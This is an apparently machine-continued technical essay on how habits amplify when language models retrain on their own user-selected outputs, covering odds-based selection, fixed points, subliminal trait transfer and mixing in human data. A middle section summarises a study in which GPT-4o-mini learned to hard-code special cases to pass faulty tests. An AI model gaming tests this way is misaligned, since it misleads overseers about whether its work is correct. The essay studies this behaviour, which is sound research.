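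If learners always pick the most probable language, the first language in the same example ends up at 95% instead of 60%. Any prior between 50% and 95% gives the same result, so a slight initial preference has the same effect as a strong one. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the method behind neural network training, can resemble this kind of learner. But a trained language model also samples its outputs, so neither kind of learner matches it exactly.

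For the rate of a habit, a simple version treats the prior as a number of imaginary traces. If the prior is worth c traces that show the habit at rate b, and the learner sees n real traces at rate h, its new rate is on average

(n·h + c·b) / (n + c)

Suppose b is 20% and the prior is worth 100 traces. If 5% of 1,000 real traces show the habit, the new model shows it at a rate of 6.4%, and after ten rounds the rate is about 14%, although R is 1 throughout. With 10,000 real traces, the first round raises the rate only to 5.15%. If b were below 5%, the habit would fade instead. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) describes a similar result for people who learn how often to use each of two variants. Each variant's frequency drifts at random, with an added bias that depends on the learner's expectations and the number of examples they hear.

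The rate b can differ from the habit's rate in the untrained model's own output, because b also reflects how easily training teaches the habit. A developer could estimate b by running the loop with random selection from several starting rates and seeing where the rates converge. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this kind of loop to reveal what models assume, with examples in the prompt in place of training. According to the paper, though, neural networks are not Bayesian learners, and the loop can degenerate as models gradually forget improbable events.

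In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for these effects in two models with 7 billion parameters. Over ten rounds, each model trained on 50,000 passages written by its predecessor. They report that rare forms disappeared before common ones and that verb forms became more regular. They also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. Without a filter, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the passages, which is selection with an R of 1, did not prevent the decline, but keeping the 70% that another model rated most useful for reading tasks did.

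The decline is further evidence that neutral selection alone doesn't preserve every feature. It is weaker evidence that the learner's prior caused the loss, because by default the models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and left out the least likely words. Both settings remove rare forms even if learning is perfectly faithful.

### Restarting from the base model

In each round, a developer can fine-tune either the original base model or the latest fine-tuned model. If they restart from the base model, a habit passes from one round to the next only through the traces, and the base model's prior applies again each time. If they continue from the latest model, the new model starts with its predecessor's habits and also trains on its predecessor's traces.

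The difference matters if training stops before the model fully matches the data. Suppose training closes nine tenths of the gap between the starting model's rate and the rate in the data. The base model shows the habit at 1%, and the latest model shows it at 5%. When R is 1, the rate in the training data is also 5%.

| | Starting rate | Rate after training at R = 1 | R needed for growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
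| Restart from the base model | 1% | 4.6% | Above about 1.09 |
| Continue from the latest model | 5% | 5% | Above 1 |

A restart therefore pushes a habit's rate down if the base model seldom shows the habit, and up if the base model shows it often. If the base model's rate were 20%, the rate after a restart would rise from 5% to 6.5% even without selection. Restarting also doesn't remove errors that are already in the traces. GPT-2's quotation marks multiplied under beam search even though Taori and Hashimoto returned to the original pretrained weights every round.

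Continuing to train the same model, instead of restarting from the original, does not by itself amplify a habit. If a model trains on its own unselected outputs, sampled at a temperature of 1, the pushes towards and away from a habit cancel out on average at the first update. Any later movement comes from chance or from imperfections in training. But if selection consistently favours a habit, the habit can build up further in a model that keeps training than in one that restarts.

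Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When training continued from the latest model, the "lucky" and "bliss" traits grew each round, in some runs to an extreme. When training restarted each round, traits mostly held steady or faded. The only restarted set-up that showed growth combined a constant learning rate with a large data set, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

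The pairs favoured whatever distinguished the latest model from the initial one, including the trait, so R was in effect above 1 for the trait in every round. A restarted model learns this difference from the beginning each time, whereas a continuing model adds it to what it has already learned. The experiment is therefore evidence that restarting limits the effect of a persistent preference, but it does not show that continuing would amplify a habit that the pairs did not favour.

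### A habit that grew although the data excluded it

Training can increase a habit even when the data contains no examples of it, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. In the cases covered so far, the habit's rate after training depended on its rate in the data, even if the learner distorted it.

They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems whose prompts included test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special rule for the faulty case, which the researchers counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

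1. The researchers told the model in its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the task) to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It then hacked in 28% of its attempts.
2. They sampled ten attempts per problem, selected ones without a hack, and removed any remaining hacks with a judge model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, but with the encouraging instruction deleted.

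The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, the hack rate fell, as they expected. No accepted trace contained a hack, so R was zero and, under the odds rule, the habit should have vanished.

The reasoning that preceded the programs may explain this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. It wrote this reasoning under an instruction to care about tests, and training taught it to reason the same way without the instruction. On new problems, the same reasoning sometimes ended in a hack.

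GPT-4o also hacked more after training on the same examples, which would not be expected if the effect relied on hidden signals specific to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after the training, but every model still hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the visible content of the reasoning contributes to the effect.

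In replies to the post, one reader suspected that the filter had mainly kept problems that were hard to hack. Sampling ten attempts per problem reduces this concern because it often yields an honest solution even where hacks are common. Another reader objected to the claim that this training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. The ordinary training had kept the instruction, so the model may have learned to hack only when told to.

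Several readers asked for a training run on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is essential to the effect. Azarbal agreed it would be valuable, but the post doesn't report one. The researchers saw the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading commercial models hack today.

The deleted instruction is the detail most relevant to a deployment loop. Suppose an assistant asks questions first in 30% of traces when its system prompt tells it to be careful, and in 5% otherwise. The developer trains on a random sample of the careful traces but removes the system prompt to save space. A model that reproduces the habit at the rate in its training data will then ask first in 30% of traces without the prompt. The habit has grown sixfold in that setting even though R = 1, because training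 carried behaviour over from the setting with the prompt. In one production case described later, a verbal habit also spread between product settings.

### Subliminal learning

Training data may also transmit a trait when the text neither shows the trait nor recognisably refers to it. Cloud and colleagues introduced this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers with cats.

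Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They found no transfer between models with different random starting weights. Their theoretical explanation is that when teacher and student share starting weights, imitating any of the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated topics, moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights moved.

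Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect depended on the addition's rank, which sets its size. Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training, and in 9.1% after training at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The rank-32 student named wolves in only 12.9% of answers when the prompt was left out at test time.

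Later results contradict part of this account. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all its weights. They also found much weaker transfer between different models. The table compares students of biased teachers with control students, which learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control student | Median rise among those students |
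| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers also disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points to earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, and argues that a student can pick up the signal only if it started from the same weights as the teacher. But Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the biased teacher had begun an answer with it. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in three Pythia models and 5–36% in four OLMo models. So in the Pythia models, number frequencies alone produced much of the transfer.

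The student may not always copy the teacher's preference faithfully. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with an owl-loving teacher cannot show whether the student acquires a love of owls or only the concept of owls. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can even gain more of a different trait than of the teacher's trait.

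Deployment loops often meet the conditions that favour subliminal learning, since successive models may share a base model and a system prompt. If each round restarts from that base model, deleting all traces with a habit might not fully remove it, because training on the remaining traces could still move the new model towards its predecessor. In Cloud and colleagues' theory, however, the student moves towards the teacher but not beyond it. Subliminal learning could therefore help a habit survive at R = 1, or even at R = 0, but there is no clear reason it would make that habit grow from round to round. The cross-trait results do not rule out another habit growing in its place. Deployment traces are far more varied than lists of numbers, and none of these experiments measured the effect in a deployment loop.

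Selection therefore amplifies a habit only if the habit is over-represented among accepted traces, but the whole loop can amplify it without that. Even when R is 1 or lower, the next model may show the habit more often because of calibration error, low temperature, chance, the learner's prior, or a related behaviour in the data. Talk about tests was over-represented in the perfect-labels experiment, and particular numbers were over-represented in the case of Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, but the researchers were measuring other habits. A developer who counts only the habit in the accepted traces would miss this. Measuring how often the new model shows the habit on a fixed set of requests, under the system prompt it will have in use, would catch the change whatever its cause.

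## Where the loop settles when it trains only on its own accepted traces

With a faithful learner and no human data, each round multiplies a habit's odds by R. Over repeated rounds, the habit's rate approaches a fixed point that depends on R and on whether R changes as the habit spreads.

### When R stays constant

At a fixed point, the habit's share of the accepted traces equals its base rate:

h = hR / (1 + h(R − 1))

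The equation holds if h is 0. For any other h, dividing both sides by h and rearranging gives (1 − h)(R − 1) = 0, so h is 1 or R is 1.

| R | Fixed points | Where a habit at 5% ends up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | 0% (unstable) and 100% (stable) | 100% |
| Exactly 1 | Every rate, none of them stable | 5% |
| Below 1 | 0% (stable) and 100% (unstable) | 0% |

The size of R affects only how long this takes. A habit at 5% reaches 95% after 33 rounds if R is 1.2 and after 121 rounds if R is 1.05. At one round a month, 121 rounds take about ten years, and few products stay the same for that long.

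If training reproduces the habit slightly imperfectly, the habit's rate stays below 100%. Suppose each round of training loses the habit in one of every hundred traces that should show it. With an R of 1.2, the rate then settles at 94%. If R is below about 1.01, the habit disappears because selection no longer makes up for the loss.

A habit is strictly preserved only if R is exactly 1. If R is 1.01, a habit that starts at 5% eventually takes over, and if R is 0.99, it eventually dies out. Both changes are very slow, and at 1.01 the rate is only 5.5% after ten rounds and takes 592 rounds to reach 95%. A developer can therefore treat the habit as preserved over a few rounds, even though nothing in the loop keeps its rate constant.

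In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove a more general result about this fragility. In their model, each output has a reward, a score that determines how readily users choose it. If the starting model produces some outputs that score only slightly below the best, a tiny change in the scores can lead to an end state that shares no outputs with the end state under the original scores. The theorem compares only the end states, which may be many rounds away. Mixing in reference data can remove the instability.

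### When R changes as the habit spreads

If R varies with h, the loop can also have fixed points between 0% and 100%, wherever R equals 1. For example, R = 1.5 − h and R = 0.8 + 0.4h both equal 1 when h is 50%, but they have opposite effects.

| | Start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R = 1.5 − h | 5% | 21.7% | 40.5% | 49.4% | 50% |
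| R = 1.5 − h | 90% | 62.5% | 52.9% | 50.2% | 50% |
| R = 0.8 + 0.4h | 45% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 0% |
| R = 0.8 + 0.4h | 55% | 57.9% | 62.5% | 77.3% | 100% |

When R falls as the habit spreads, a habit rate of 50% is stable. When R rises as the habit spreads, the habit fades if it starts below 50% and takes over if it starts above.

Close to such a point, each round multiplies the distance from it by about 1 + h(1 − h)s, where s is the slope of R. With R = 1.5 − h, the slope is −1 and the distance shrinks by a quarter each round. With R = 0.8 + 0.4h, it grows by a tenth. If R fell very steeply, the rate would overshoot the point. At 50%, a slope below −8 would make the rate swing further away each round, but users are unlikely to react so strongly that R drops by more than 0.08 for each percentage point.

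Repetition could make R fall. Users may welcome an occasional question before an edit but find it tiresome in every session. A stock phrase may seem friendly until readers recognise it as a sign of machine-written text.

Familiarity could make R rise. A team whose scripts depend on the assistant's usual report format will start rejecting reports in any other format. A judge model that the developer retrains from the latest assistant could also come to favour that assistant's habits. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. This supports the idea that a model can change its users' preferences, although opinions on a topic differ from a taste for a phrase or a way of working.

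An intermediate rate can also arise without any change in R. Suppose asking first has an R above 1 on vague requests and below 1 on clear ones. A faithful learner that can tell them apart will eventually ask first on every vague request and never on a clear one. If 20% of requests are vague, the overall rate settles at 20%.

At a resting point of 50%, a developer would measure an R of 1, as in the neutral case. To tell the two apart, the developer could vary the habit's rate, h, through the system prompt, give users time to get used to the new rate, and measure R again. If R = 1.5 − h, R would be 1.2 at a rate of 30% and 0.8 at 70%, while in the neutral case it would be 1 at both.

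### When users pick one of several candidates

Some products show several outputs at once. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for a prompt, and the data set JourneyDB collects images that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when a model trains on such choices round after round. One round has three steps:

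1. The current model generates K candidates independently.
2. The user picks one of them. Each candidate x has a reward r(x) and a weight e^r(x), and the chance that the user picks it is its weight divided by the total weight of all K candidates.
3. The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs exactly.

A round multiplies the probability of each output by a reweighting factor:

H(x) = average of K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + total weight of the other K − 1 candidates)

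The average is over all the other candidates the model might have generated. The fraction is always below K, so no output can become more than K times as common in one round. With four candidates, a habit at 5% cannot exceed 20% after one round. Even if users picked a candidate with the habit whenever they saw one, the rate would reach only 18.5%, because 81.5% of the groups would contain no such candidate.

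More candidates make selection stronger. The table shows a habit that starts at 5%, where an output with the habit has 1.5 times the weight of one without it.

| Candidates per choice | Habit's rate after one round | R in that round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.0% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 1.34 |
| Unlimited | 7.3% | 1.50 |

When there are very many candidates, the total weight in a group is close to K times the mean weight, so H(x) approaches the output's weight divided by the mean weight. This is the odds rule again, with weights in place of acceptance rates. After t such rounds, each output's probability is its original probability times e^(t·r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives the same result when the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1/t. Each further round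 therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty.

### Why the variety runs out

Ferbach and colleagues prove that in each round the mean weight rises by at least

((K − 1) / K) × variance of the weights / largest possible weight

The proof compares the user's pick with the average candidate in the same group:

1. Within a group, the expected weight of the pick exceeds the group's mean weight by the sum of (difference in weight)² over all pairs of candidates, divided by K times the group's total weight.
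2. A group has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the expected squared difference for each pair is twice the variance. The sum is therefore K(K − 1) times the variance on average.
3. The group's total weight is at most K times the largest possible weight. Dividing by K times this maximum gives the bound.

In the example with four candidates, the variance is 0.0119 and the largest weight is 1.5, so the mean weight must rise by at least 0.0059. It rises by 0.0078.

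The bound resembles Price's equation because, with unlimited candidates, the gain is exactly the variance of the weights divided by their mean. This is Price's covariance formula applied to the weight itself, since a quantity's covariance with itself is its variance.

The mean weight cannot exceed the largest weight, so its gains must shrink towards zero, and the variance must shrink with them. At a fixed point, all the outputs that the model still produces have the same reward, so a habit that changes the reward has a rate of 0% or 100%. If outputs have equal rewards, any mixture of them is a fixed point.

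Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, of these fixed points, the loop reaches the one where the model produces only the highest-reward outputs the starting model could produce, in the same relative proportions as at the start. A habit that users don't care about therefore ends at the rate it originally had among those outputs, not at its original overall rate.

Suppose 500 of the starting model's 10,000 outputs contain a stock phrase. Only 100 outputs have the highest reward, and 30 of these contain the phrase. If the 10,000 outputs represent the model's distribution exactly, the phrase's share of outputs rises from 5% to 30% and stays there. The phrase's R is above 1 while worse outputs are disappearing and reaches 1 when only the best are left. A developer who measured R only at the end would find no sign that selection had favoured the phrase.

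### What the proof assumes

The most demanding assumption is unlimited model capacity. The next model must be able to represent any distribution and match the distribution of the selected outputs exactly, which makes it a faithful learner for every feature at once. A real language model can't learn to favour one output without also changing the probabilities of similar ones. With a finite number of traces, some of the best outputs may also disappear by chance.

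The starting model must give the highest-reward outputs a probability above zero. If its outputs can get arbitrarily close to the highest reward without reaching it, the mean weight still converges to the maximum, but the model keeps concentrating on a smaller and smaller set of outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues assume that all users share one fixed reward. Zhao and colleagues allow random variation in how users value an output and still prove convergence. With unlimited candidates, only the outputs with the highest weight averaged over this variation survive. Their results also hold separately for each prompt. However, they draw the random part independently for each candidate, so a user in their model has no consistent taste across candidates.

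Consistent differences between users can preserve variety, but they don't always. Suppose 30% of users always want the assistant to ask first and 70% always want it not to. If each user sees a single trace and accepts it only if it suits them, users accept 30% of traces with the habit (a_H) and 70% of traces without it (a_N). The ratio R is then 0.43, so the habit dies out.

If users instead choose from several candidates, the number of candidates determines whether the habit survives. With a large number, nearly everyone finds one that suits them, and 30% of the picks show the habit. The next model asks first in 30% of its traces, and the rate stays there. With four candidates, where users pick at random if nothing suits them, the rate settles at about 12%. With two or three, the habit dies out because too few of the users who want a question are offered one.

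### Two image generators without real data

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator first trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, a simulated user selected 2,500 of them through K-way choices, and the researchers retrained the generator on those 2,500. A separate classifier, which was right about 92% of the time on test images, supplied the reward.

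In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the mean reward rose steadily and the generator's output collapsed to airplanes. This is the constant-R case, in which users prefer a feature and it spreads until almost every output has it.

In the other experiment, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigned to any class. The reward did not specify a class to favour, yet the class proportions became increasingly unequal. Three independent runs gave similar curves.

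This happens because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so choosing images by confidence also favours those classes. Even small differences in confidence matter. If the classifier gives one image a confidence of 0.99 and another 0.95, the rewards differ by 0.6, and the user is about 1.8 times as likely to pick the first image as the second.

In the earlier "All done!" example, a correlated feature had only a limited effect because users set the mix of easy and hard tasks. The image generator itself determines the class of each image, so one round's imbalance becomes the starting point for the next.

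When a request leaves a choice open, such as which programming library to use, a coding assistant makes that choice itself. If programs that use one library pass the tests more often, selection will make that library more common, along with any comment style that tends to come with it. This would happen even among attempts at the same request, so grouping traces by request would not remove the effect. To remove it, the developer would also have to compare programs that use the same library.

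Checking the quality of individual outputs might not reveal the problem. In both image experiments, precision, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, improved during retraining. But a measure comparing the whole set of generated images with the real set became much worse, mainly because the class proportions were unequal.

### When preferences follow the model

Wei and colleagues start from the same K-way choice but let users' preferences change. They describe each output by a list of features and the users by a list of preferences over those features. The better the two match, the higher the reward. After each round, the preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

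This produces an R that rises with h. Suppose outputs with and without a habit have unrelated features, users choose among very many candidates, and preferences adapt fully in each round. Then

R = e^(τ(2h − 1))

where τ is how strongly users' choices depend on the reward. R is 1 when h is 50%, lower below that rate and higher above it. With τ = 0.2, it runs from 0.82 to 1.22, almost the same as in the earlier example with a tipping point.

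With fixed preferences, the starting model and the reward determine the end state. When users' preferences follow the model, Wei and colleagues prove that every possible output has an end state in which the model produces only that output and users prefer exactly its features. The loop's starting point determines which end state it reaches. If one output has a sufficient initial advantage, the model converges to producing only that output, and the share of all other outputs shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round.

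The proof requires a large advantage. If outputs have unrelated features, one output must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users' preferences must already be close to that output's features. A smaller lead may also be enough, but the theorem does not cover it.

In the experiments, an initial preference among users was enough to make one category dominate the output. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. After ten rounds with users who initially preferred sports, more than 90% of GPT-2's news texts were about sports.

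These runs barely test the effect of changing preferences, however, because users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, the original preference still had a weight of about 82%. In a run where preferences moved 30% of the way each round, the share of airplanes still grew, but more slowly. Preferences first drifted towards the generator's even mix of classes, which weakened the selection, then moved back towards airplanes as they became more common.

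Lock-in also requires that users can distinguish the outputs. If two outputs have identical features, users have no reason to prefer either, and every mixture of the two is a fixed point. Two wordings that users don't tell apart would therefore keep their relative proportions even as they displaced all the others.

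## How the share of fresh human data moves the resting point

If R stays above 1 and a model trains only on its own accepted traces, the habit ends up in every trace. Adding examples written by people changes this, because the habit appears in those examples at the human rate g, however common it has become in the model's traces.

### The mixing equation

Suppose people supply a share α of each round's training data and accepted traces supply the rest. With a faithful learner, the habit's next rate is the weighted average of its rates in the two sources:

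next rate = αg + (1 − α) × hR / (1 + h(R − 1))

If a habit appears in 5% of a model's traces, and traces with the habit are accepted 1.5 times as often as traces without it (R = 1.5), the habit makes up 7.3% of the accepted traces. Suppose 20% of the training data is human and also shows the habit at a rate of 5% (g = 5%). The model's next rate is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 7.3% = 6.9%. After ten rounds the rate is 30%, compared with 75% without human data. With the human data, it eventually levels off at 45%.

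If R is 1, the equation reduces to αg + (1 − α)h, and the distance between h and g shrinks by a fraction α each round. With α = 20% and g = 5%, a habit at 25% falls to 21% after one round and to about 7% after ten. h converges to g for any α above zero, but with α = 1% it takes 69 rounds to halve the distance.

If R is above 1 and g is between 0% and 100%, the resting point is above g for every α below 100%. When the model's rate equals g, the accepted traces show the habit more often than g, so the mixture does too and the rate rises. When every trace shows the habit, the human examples without it lower the rate. The resting point therefore lies between g and 100%. By the same reasoning, the resting point is below g when R is below 1.

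Setting the next rate equal to h and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

(R − 1)h² + (αR − (R − 1)(1 + αg))h − αg = 0

If R is above 1 and g is above 0, the product of the two roots is negative, so only one root is positive. The loop ends at that root whatever the starting rate. For R = 1.5 and g = 5%, the equation simplifies to h² − (1 − 2.95α)h − 0.1α = 0. With α = 20%, the positive root is (0.41 + √(0.41² + 0.08)) / 2 ≈ 0.45.

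| Human share (α) | Resting rate with R = 1.5, g = 5% | With R = 1.5, g = 0% | With R = 1.2, g = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| 10% | 72% | 70% | 46% |
| 20% | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| One third | 19% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 0% | 6% |

A small amount of human data barely limits the habit. Even when people write half of the data, a habit with R = 1.5 rests at almost twice the human rate.

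If the human data never shows the habit, so that g = 0, the positive root is

h = ((1 − α)R − 1) / (R − 1)

The resting point is above zero only if (1 − α)R exceeds 1. While a habit is rare, selection multiplies its rate by nearly R and the human data multiplies it by 1 − α, so the habit dies out if the product is 1 or less. Eliminating it takes a human share of at least 1 − 1/R, which is one sixth for R = 1.2, one third for R = 1.5 and three quarters for R = 4. This works only if the human data is free of the habit. With R = 1.5 and one third human data, a habit found in 1% of the human examples rests at about 8%.

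The resting rates in the table assume a constant R. Even if R changes, the habit's next rate in a faithful learner must lie between αg and αg + 1 − α, because its rate among accepted traces is always between 0% and 100%. With 80% human data and g = 5%, the next rate is between 4% and 24%.

### The same balance in genetics

Geneticists use the same equation for a gene variant that selection favours and mutation destroys. In each generation, selection multiplies the variant's odds by its relative fitness, and mutation then turns a fraction of its copies into other variants. If R is the relative fitness and α is the mutation rate, the variant's frequency settles at the value given by the g = 0 formula above. Manfred Eigen derived this threshold in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. If copying errors are too frequent, selection cannot preserve even the fittest sequence.

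When g is above zero, the human data acts like mutation in both directions, as if a fraction α(1 − g) of the traces with the habit lost it and a fraction αg of those without it gained it.

Far above the survival threshold, the resting rate is roughly αg / (1 − (1 − α)R). The numerator is the supply of new examples with the habit, and the denominator is the fraction of existing examples that disappears each round. With α = 50%, R = 1.5 and g = 5%, this gives 2.5% / 25% = 10%, close to the exact 9%. The usual approximation for harmful gene variants has the same form, with the mutation rate divided by the loss of fitness. A mutation that arises in one copy in 100,000 and reduces fitness by 1% settles at a frequency of about 0.1%.

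Mutation changes so few copies of a gene that even weak selection outweighs it, whereas a developer may replace a fifth or half of the training data with fresh human data. Migration is a closer analogy, since an island population can receive a large share of its members from the mainland in every generation.

### Guarantees when users pick from several candidates

The mixing equation tracks a single habit. Ferbach and colleagues prove results for all of a model's outputs at once, in the loop where users pick one of K candidates. Each round also includes a share α of reference data from a fixed distribution, which the model matches at the start.

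Their first result is that selection still raises the reward. In every later round, the mean weight of the outputs (the average of e^r, where r is the reward) exceeds its starting value by at least

α²(1 − α) × ((K − 1) / K) × starting variance of the weights / largest possible weight

This guaranteed gain is largest at α = 2/3 and falls to zero as α approaches zero. The fall to zero is a weakness of the bound, because less reference data leaves selection more room to raise the reward. With unlimited candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove that the gain after many rounds is at least (1 − α) times the starting variance divided by the largest weight, which does not fall to zero as α does.

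The second result of Ferbach and colleagues limits how far the model can move from the reference data, provided α exceeds (K − 1)/K. The limit follows from a short calculation:

1. Selection can make an output at most K times as common in one round.
2. If an output is currently at most C times as common as in the reference data, it can be at most α + (1 − α)KC times as common after the next round.
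3. If (1 − α)K is below 1, this multiple can never exceed α / (1 − (1 − α)K), however many rounds follow.

With four candidates and 80% reference data, a habit's rate is limited to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times its rate in the reference data, so a habit at 5% there cannot exceed 20%. With two candidates, the limit is 1.33 times, or 6.7% for the same habit.

The requirement that α exceed (K − 1)/K is the survival threshold from the mixing equation with R set to K, the largest possible growth factor, so it covers the worst case. If an output with the habit has only 1.5 times the weight of one without it, R is about 1.33 with four candidates while the habit is rare. Fresh human data free of the habit then needs to make up only a quarter of the total to eliminate it, whereas the general guarantee requires more than three quarters.

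An experiment also suggests that less real data can be enough. Ferbach and colleagues repeated their image run that rewarded the classifier's confidence, but mixed one part synthetic images with two parts real photographs. The class proportions stayed roughly equal instead of becoming increasingly unequal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. If each of the 2,500 selected images came from its own group of the 50,000 generated images, K was 20 and the theorem would have required more than 95% real data, compared with the two thirds they used.

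Zhao and colleagues prove that when users vary in how they value an output, the loop converges to a single end state from any starting model if α, the share of reference data, exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. Each round multiplies the model's maximum possible distance from that state by K(1 − α). With two candidates and 75% reference data, this maximum halves every round.

Reference data also limits how much small reward errors can change the end state. With two candidates and 75% reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 shifts the model's distribution by at most 2.5 percentage points, even after unlimited rounds.

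When the number of candidates, K, is finite, it is not known whether the loop always converges with a smaller share of reference data. The required share rises with K, yet with unlimited candidates any share above zero is enough, as long as the best outputs have a positive probability in both the starting model and the reference data. This suggests that the finite-K requirement is stricter than necessary. Zhao and colleagues list the dependence on K among their open problems.

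### When preferences follow the model

When users' preferences follow the model, the starting point can decide which outputs take over. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data removes this dependence. The loop then has one end state, for both the model and its users' preferences, and reaches it from any start. The condition is

(1 − α) × (2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) + 4τe^(4τ)) < 1

where τ is how strongly users' choices depend on the reward. The bracket limits how much one round can magnify a difference between two starting points, and the reference data has to shrink that difference faster than the loop magnifies it.

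The condition is very demanding. Even if users choose almost at random, so that τ is close to zero, α must exceed 83%. (A derivation in the paper's appendix supports a smaller constant, which would reduce this to 67%.)

A smaller share of fresh data can be enough when there are only two kinds of output. In the earlier example where R = e^(τ(2h − 1)), if half of the reference data shows the habit, setting the next rate equal to h gives a single resting point, at 50%, when α is at least τ/(2 + τ).

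| Strength of preference (τ) | Reference share required by the general condition | Reference share needed in the two-output case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 92% | 9% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 33% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 71% |

When the share of reference data is below the value in the last column, the habit's final rate depends on its starting rate. With τ = 1 and 20% reference data, for example, the habit ends at about 81% if it starts above 50% and at about 19% if it starts below. The general condition has to cover every possible set of outputs and every reference distribution, so it is stricter than this case requires.

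In their image experiments, Wei and colleagues set τ to 5, a value at which the general condition allows almost no synthetic data. A reference share of 90% still kept all ten classes close to equal for 20 rounds, whether the simulated users initially preferred airplanes or cats.

The researchers also tried smaller shares of real photographs with users who preferred airplanes. With 20%, airplanes took over slightly less than they had with none. With 50%, they levelled off at around half of the output. With 80%, they stayed below half, and every other class remained above 8%.

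The mixing equation gives a similar result for the middle case. At first, an image that the classifier firmly recognises as an airplane gets about 148 times the weight of any other, so nearly all the picks are airplanes. If 10% of the real half also shows airplanes, the resting rate should be about 55%. The equation is much worse at predicting speed. Without real data, a faithful learner would have reached 94% airplanes after one round, while the actual generator took about 20 rounds to pass 95%. A learner that closes only part of the gap each round has the same resting point, provided each round continues from the latest model.

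### Model collapse has a different cause

Research on human data in training loops often concerns model collapse, in which a model retrained on its own output loses variety and drifts away from the original data. Chance and imperfect learning can cause collapse without any selection, even when R is 1. The amount of human data that prevents collapse may therefore be too small to stop a habit that users favour.

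Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that retraining on a mix of real and synthetic data is stable if the first model fits the real data well and the share of real data is large enough. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the proof covers only mixtures with at most one third synthetic data. They extend the result to any synthetic share, provided the best achievable model is close enough to the real data. Both results apply only when retraining starts near that best model.

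Whether the developer keeps old data also matters. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) reports that earlier studies have shown models can degrade without limit if each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), among others, found that the degradation stays bounded if the developer keeps the original real data and adds each new batch to it.

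This accumulation slows the growth of a favoured habit but does not stop it. Suppose the habit appears in 5% of the original examples, R is 1.5, and each round adds an equal number of accepted traces.

| | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the old data | 75% | 100% |
| Keep all the data | 12% | 100% |

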